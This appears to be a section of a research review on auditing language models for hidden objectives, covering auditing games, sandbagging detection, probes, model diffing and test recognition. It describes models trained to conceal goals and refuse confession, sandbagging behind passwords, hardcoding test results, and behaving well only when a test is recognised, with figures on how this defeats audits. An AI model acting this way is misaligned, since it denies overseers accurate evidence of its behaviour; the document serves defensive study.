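
### Searching for inputs that reveal a hidden objective

In the maze experiments, a program could generate levels where the proxy goal failed. The possible inputs to language models are far more varied. Researchers test auditors by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether the auditors find it.

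Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the models that score answers during training. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of these flaws as 52. One was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate does not belong. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to conceal its objective and gave it to four teams who did not know the objective. The teams could use behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data.

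Three of the four teams found the objective. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). One failure cannot prove that the data were necessary, but it is what we would expect from the corridor problem, because auditors can use training data to work out where to look.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent to repeat the game many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers also trained every model not to confess, either by having it imitate evasive answers or by using KTO, a stricter method that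 also penalises confessions.

The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It could make ten guesses per investigation, and one correct guess counted as success.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9 |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3 |
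| Generated openings that the model's answer must continue | 51.6 |
| Generated prompts after which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2 |
| Generated text that the model continues outside the chat format | 58.0 |

For the last three tools, a second model wrote a varied set of inputs. When the agent wrote the inputs itself, the same tools did no better than ordinary conversation. Much of their benefit therefore came from the variety of inputs.

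The success rate also depended heavily on how the models had acquired their behaviour. Having a model continue text outside the chat format revealed the behaviour in more than 80% of investigations of document-trained models, perhaps partly because this prompts the model to reproduce the kind of document it was trained on. For models that had learned from conversations and then gone through the stricter training, the success rate averaged 22.2% across tools, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

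*How to train your model organism* (2026) found that audits relying on conversation succeeded more often when the model readily put its planted bias into words, with a correlation of 0.79. If a model does not describe its own behaviour, a conversational audit that finds no bias is therefore only weak evidence that the model has none.

### Models that hide an ability

A model can also sandbag, meaning it performs worse on a test than it could. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of auditors five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were benign. Models in the game could also have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

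The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three benign models as sandbaggers. The sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked genuine. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the auditors classified two of the five correctly.

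Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The game involved only one team and five models, so it cannot give precise detection rates. Sandbagging that arises without deliberate training may be easier or harder to find.

### Comparing many training runs

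An auditor can retrain with different seeds and search for inputs on which the resulting policies behave differently. This requires repeating the training, but the auditor does not need to know the right answer for those inputs.

*Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (Ley, Tang and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to the reasons behind predictions. The researchers trained 1,000 small networks on financial data, such as records for predicting whether a borrower will default, and changed only the seed that set the initial weights. The networks performed similarly but often disagreed about which features of a person's record mattered most. Explanations were more consistent between ensembles, which each averaged several networks, than between single networks.

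Consistency is useful to someone who wants to know why a bank refused a loan, but averaging hides disagreements that an auditor would find informative.

Comparing seeds also misses rare outcomes. If 5% of seeds produce a harmful policy, ten runs will include none about 60% of the time. The method fails completely when every seed leads to the same proxy goal, as in CoinRun. For a large language model, developers can usually afford to repeat only the last stage of training. Repeating only that stage would have missed most of the variation in Yang and Park's experiments.

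### Adding noise to the weights

An auditor who has the weights can create variants of a network without retraining it. Ley and colleagues added random noise to the weights of one layer and averaged the results. The effect on agreement between explanations depended critically on which layer they chose. They also sampled networks along paths of nearly constant loss that connect two trained networks. Together, the two techniques improved agreement by up to five times as much as ordinary ensembles built from the same number of trained networks.

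Noise might also expose sandbagging. If a model has learned to underperform, a little noise could disrupt the underperformance more than the ability it hides, and the score would rise. Taylor and colleagues tried noise only after their game had ended, when everyone knew the answers. They thought it showed promise but did not find strong evidence that it would have changed the result.

The same amount of noise can affect policies with equal reward differently, as it did with the humanoid controllers. But rescaling a network's weights can change its sensitivity to noise without changing its behaviour, so a noise test can wrongly flag a policy that behaves identically to a trusted one on every input.

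### Reading internal activations

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's internal activations. It requires access to those activations and usually a set of labelled examples. A probe can work even when the network does not act on the property or mention it.

Probes can find information about goals. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a small transformer on recordings of goal-directed behaviour that did not state the subgoals. Probes could partly recover those subgoals from its activations, with accuracy rising from 30% to about 50% around the middle layers. But these were the subgoals of the recorded behaviour, and representing them helps a network predict that behaviour whether or not the network has such goals itself.

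A probe can also learn the task from its own labels, in which case its success is weak evidence of what the network had learned. Mao and colleagues present their training on random rewards partly as a way to avoid this problem, because it uses no correct labels. In the sandbagging game, probes for deception correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tests, but habits such as double negatives also triggered them.

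*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) used a probe to steer training between policies with equal reward. In its number game, a policy could earn the maximum reward by reading a prohibited file or by learning that the target was always the lowest number in the allowed range. The researchers trained a probe on the base model's activations when it called permitted and prohibited tools. During reinforcement learning, they used the direction it identified to penalise the policy, which then read the file less often. The effect carried over to chess puzzles that were not part of the training.

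Using a probe as a training signal makes it less reliable as a detector. If the probe's output is used to penalise a prohibited action, the policy can lower the penalty by stopping the action or by representing it in a way the probe no longer detects. To tell which has happened, an auditor needs evidence that was not used in training.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Model diffing compares a model before and after a stage of training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) ran both versions on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the differences between their middle-layer activations on the first five tokens. The researchers translated these averages into words and also added them to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments".

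An AI agent with these results did more than twice as well at identifying the general subject of fine-tuning as agents that could only talk to the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. But when the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, most of the signal disappeared. They suspect the signal comes from overfitting to a theme that all the fine-tuning examples share. The method may therefore work much worse on a goal that develops during long and varied training.

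Kocher and colleagues compare output scores instead of activations. Their method, Diff Mining, runs both versions of the model on the same ordinary text, finds the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and counts how often each token recurs. It needs the full output scores of both models but not their weights. It outperformed the activation method at every tested mixture of ordinary text and fine-tuning data, including one with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data.

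They also tried it on a replication of Marks and colleagues' model, where the recurring tokens, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language), related to at least a third of the 52 planted biases. That proportion overstates how much an auditor would have learned, because the researchers matched the tokens against a list of the biases. An auditor without the list would have to work out from words like "aluminum" and "atomic" that the model prefers to quote the atomic numbers of elements. The tokens also depended on the reference text. Words for colours, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish, appeared when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

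Another approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how researchers can find features that are more active after fine-tuning and change them to identify which ones cause misaligned behaviour. However, an apparent difference can come partly from how researchers trained the feature dictionary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a toy model in which one such difference arose with 1,024 features for 700 underlying factors and vanished with 4,096 features for 450.

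An auditing agent can have useful internal evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion. One of the AuditBench models cheated on impossible programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results. Sparse autoencoders revealed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. On the models that were easiest to audit, tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training against confession, these tools lowered it by three to four percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of them.

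There is also no common measure for ranking these methods. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that researchers evaluated a weight-based method by how many triggering inputs it caught and the activation method by how well an agent described the fine-tuning.

All comparisons of this kind miss properties the model had before the training stage being studied. Methods that read the weights directly can also fail to distinguish the useful change from random drift, especially after training with evolution strategies.

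### When a model recognises a test

Behavioural evidence depends on the model behaving in tests as it does in use. If the model can tell the two apart, then whether it is being tested is itself a distinguishing input, and the auditor sees only how the model behaves when tested. The equivalent in the corridor problem is a corridor that tests cannot reach.

Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test and badly otherwise. If it recognises 95% of tests, it has a 36% chance of passing 20 independent tests. An auditor who initially thought such a model and a safe one equally likely should still see a 26% chance that the model is unsafe after 20 passes. If the model recognised only half of the tests, 20 passes would reduce that probability to about one in a million.

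*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell whether 746 transcripts came from tests or from real use. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. Several newer models have come out since, so these figures may understate what current systems can do.

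The comparison is easy to get wrong. All the judges rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by other models, and which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in scores. Replacing the last few messages of a conversation did not remove this effect. Models may also answer dishonestly when asked whether they are being tested.

Researchers can gather some evidence of test recognition without asking the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on six open models, and in every model the probe at the best layer separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Developers also watch for models that mention being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared how often the model does this in safety tests and in real traffic, and found similar rates except in a test of jailbreaks, which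 are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. It cautions that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

A model that recognises a test does not necessarily act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in compliance, and another in which models' stated awareness of being tested had little effect on their behaviour. By contrast, *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. The effect therefore seems to vary between models and tests. An auditor can measure it for a particular model by suppressing the internal signal for "this is a test" and repeating the evaluation, provided the suppression does not damage anything else.

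### From a difference to a motive

Varied prompts, repeated training and weight noise can all show that two policies differ, but they don't directly show why. For example, a model that adds chocolate to recipes might have a separate habit for each of 52 supposed preferences of reward models, or a single aim of pleasing reward models. A better test would be to tell the model about a new, invented preference. The model should start to satisfy it only if it has the general aim.

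Probes and model diffing can suggest a motive by revealing that a policy represents the grader or a goal. To show that the representation affects behaviour, researchers have to change it and see whether the behaviour changes. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, did this for models learning to write code under a reward with exploitable tests. They measured how well a model could judge whether its code was correct, predict whether it would pass the tests, and reason about gaps between being correct and passing the tests.

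This ability appeared before the models regularly exploited the tests, and its level predicted when exploitation would begin and how severe it would become. Removing the corresponding directions from the activations reduced exploitation. When the researchers changed the evaluator, the ability shifted to whichever gap still earned reward.

This is stronger evidence for something like reward-seeking than the exploitation alone, because a fixed trick for one set of tests would not adapt to a new evaluator. But the models could have learned a new trick from the new rewards. Removing the reasoning about the grader would make both a reward-seeker and a schemer exploit the tests less, so this experiment cannot distinguish them.
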